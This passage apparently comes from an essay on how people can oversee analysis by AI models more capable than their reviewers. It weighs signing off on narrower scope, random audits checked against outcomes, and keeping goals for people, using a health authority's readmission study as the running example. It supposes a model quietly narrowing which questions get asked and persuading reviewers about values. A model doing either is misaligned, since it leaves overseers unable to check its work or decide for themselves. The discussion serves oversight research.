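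The strongest objection is that support can restore a reviewer's attention and practice but can't give her abilities she never had. A well-rested analyst who does a study by hand every month still can't follow a method that nobody at her workplace can understand. She also can't adopt its reasoning in Smith's sense, since she couldn't explain it to the patient. Planted errors don't help much either, because the model's worst mistakes may be ones nobody there would think to plant.

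The analyst's signature could still be meaningful if it covered less of the work. She might sign for the question, the data and the exclusions, and state that she relied on the model for the estimate. The director would then know that nobody had judged the estimate, which isn't clear from an ordinary signature.

### Auditing samples and outcomes

An organisation could instead review a few reports thoroughly rather than ask for a judgment on every one. It would pick reports at random, give specialists weeks to examine them, and compare the model's predictions with what later happened. That comparison is useful when the model is more capable than its reviewers, because outcomes can reveal a bad method that nobody understood. If the model predicts that the visits will prevent 60 readmissions next year and they prevent 10, the analyst doesn't need to understand the statistics to know that something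 went wrong. She would still need a fair way to estimate how many readmissions there would have been without the visits.

Checking a random sample can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and auditors examine 50 at random and catch every serious error in the reports they read. There is still about a 60% chance that their sample contains none of the 10. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, they would need to examine about 260. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, as in some safety research, the outcome may also arrive too late to be useful.

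Smith raises the deeper objection that a system that prepares the record can settle which questions anyone asks before an official exercises any judgment, and that a review of outcomes can't detect this. The model might predict readmissions perfectly every year, and every audit would find its reports accurate, even if they never included the possibility that the authority would do more good by spending the same money on transport to appointments.

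Auditing can't be the only approach, but it is still the best of the three for finding out whether a very capable model is reliable on questions with answers, because it depends least on reviewers keeping up with the model.

### Reserving goals and values for people

Under the remaining proposal, the model does the analysis and people decide what the analysis is for. The health authority would decide how much a prevented readmission is worth and whether to favour the sickest patients, and the model would work out which programme meets those priorities. Being better at statistics doesn't entitle a model to decide what the authority should want. The proposal would also spare reviewers from spending time on nominal checks of calculations they can't follow.

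But goals don't stay separate from methods. The weighting of farms in the farm study and the definition of deception were both choices about what mattered, although the first looked like a technical setting and the second like part of the scoring. To make such choices themselves, people would have to recognise them in an analysis they don't understand.

People are also easy to persuade about values. The open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points was about whether the government should pay everyone a basic income, which is partly a question of what people owe one another. A reviewer can sometimes catch a model's factual mistakes by looking things up, but if a better arguer changes her mind about how much a readmission matters, she has nothing to check the argument against.

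Deciding on goals before reading the model's argument would help with the choices that people foresee. For the rest, the director could ask the model to list every choice that would change its recommendation, but he would then be relying on the model to identify which decisions were his to make.
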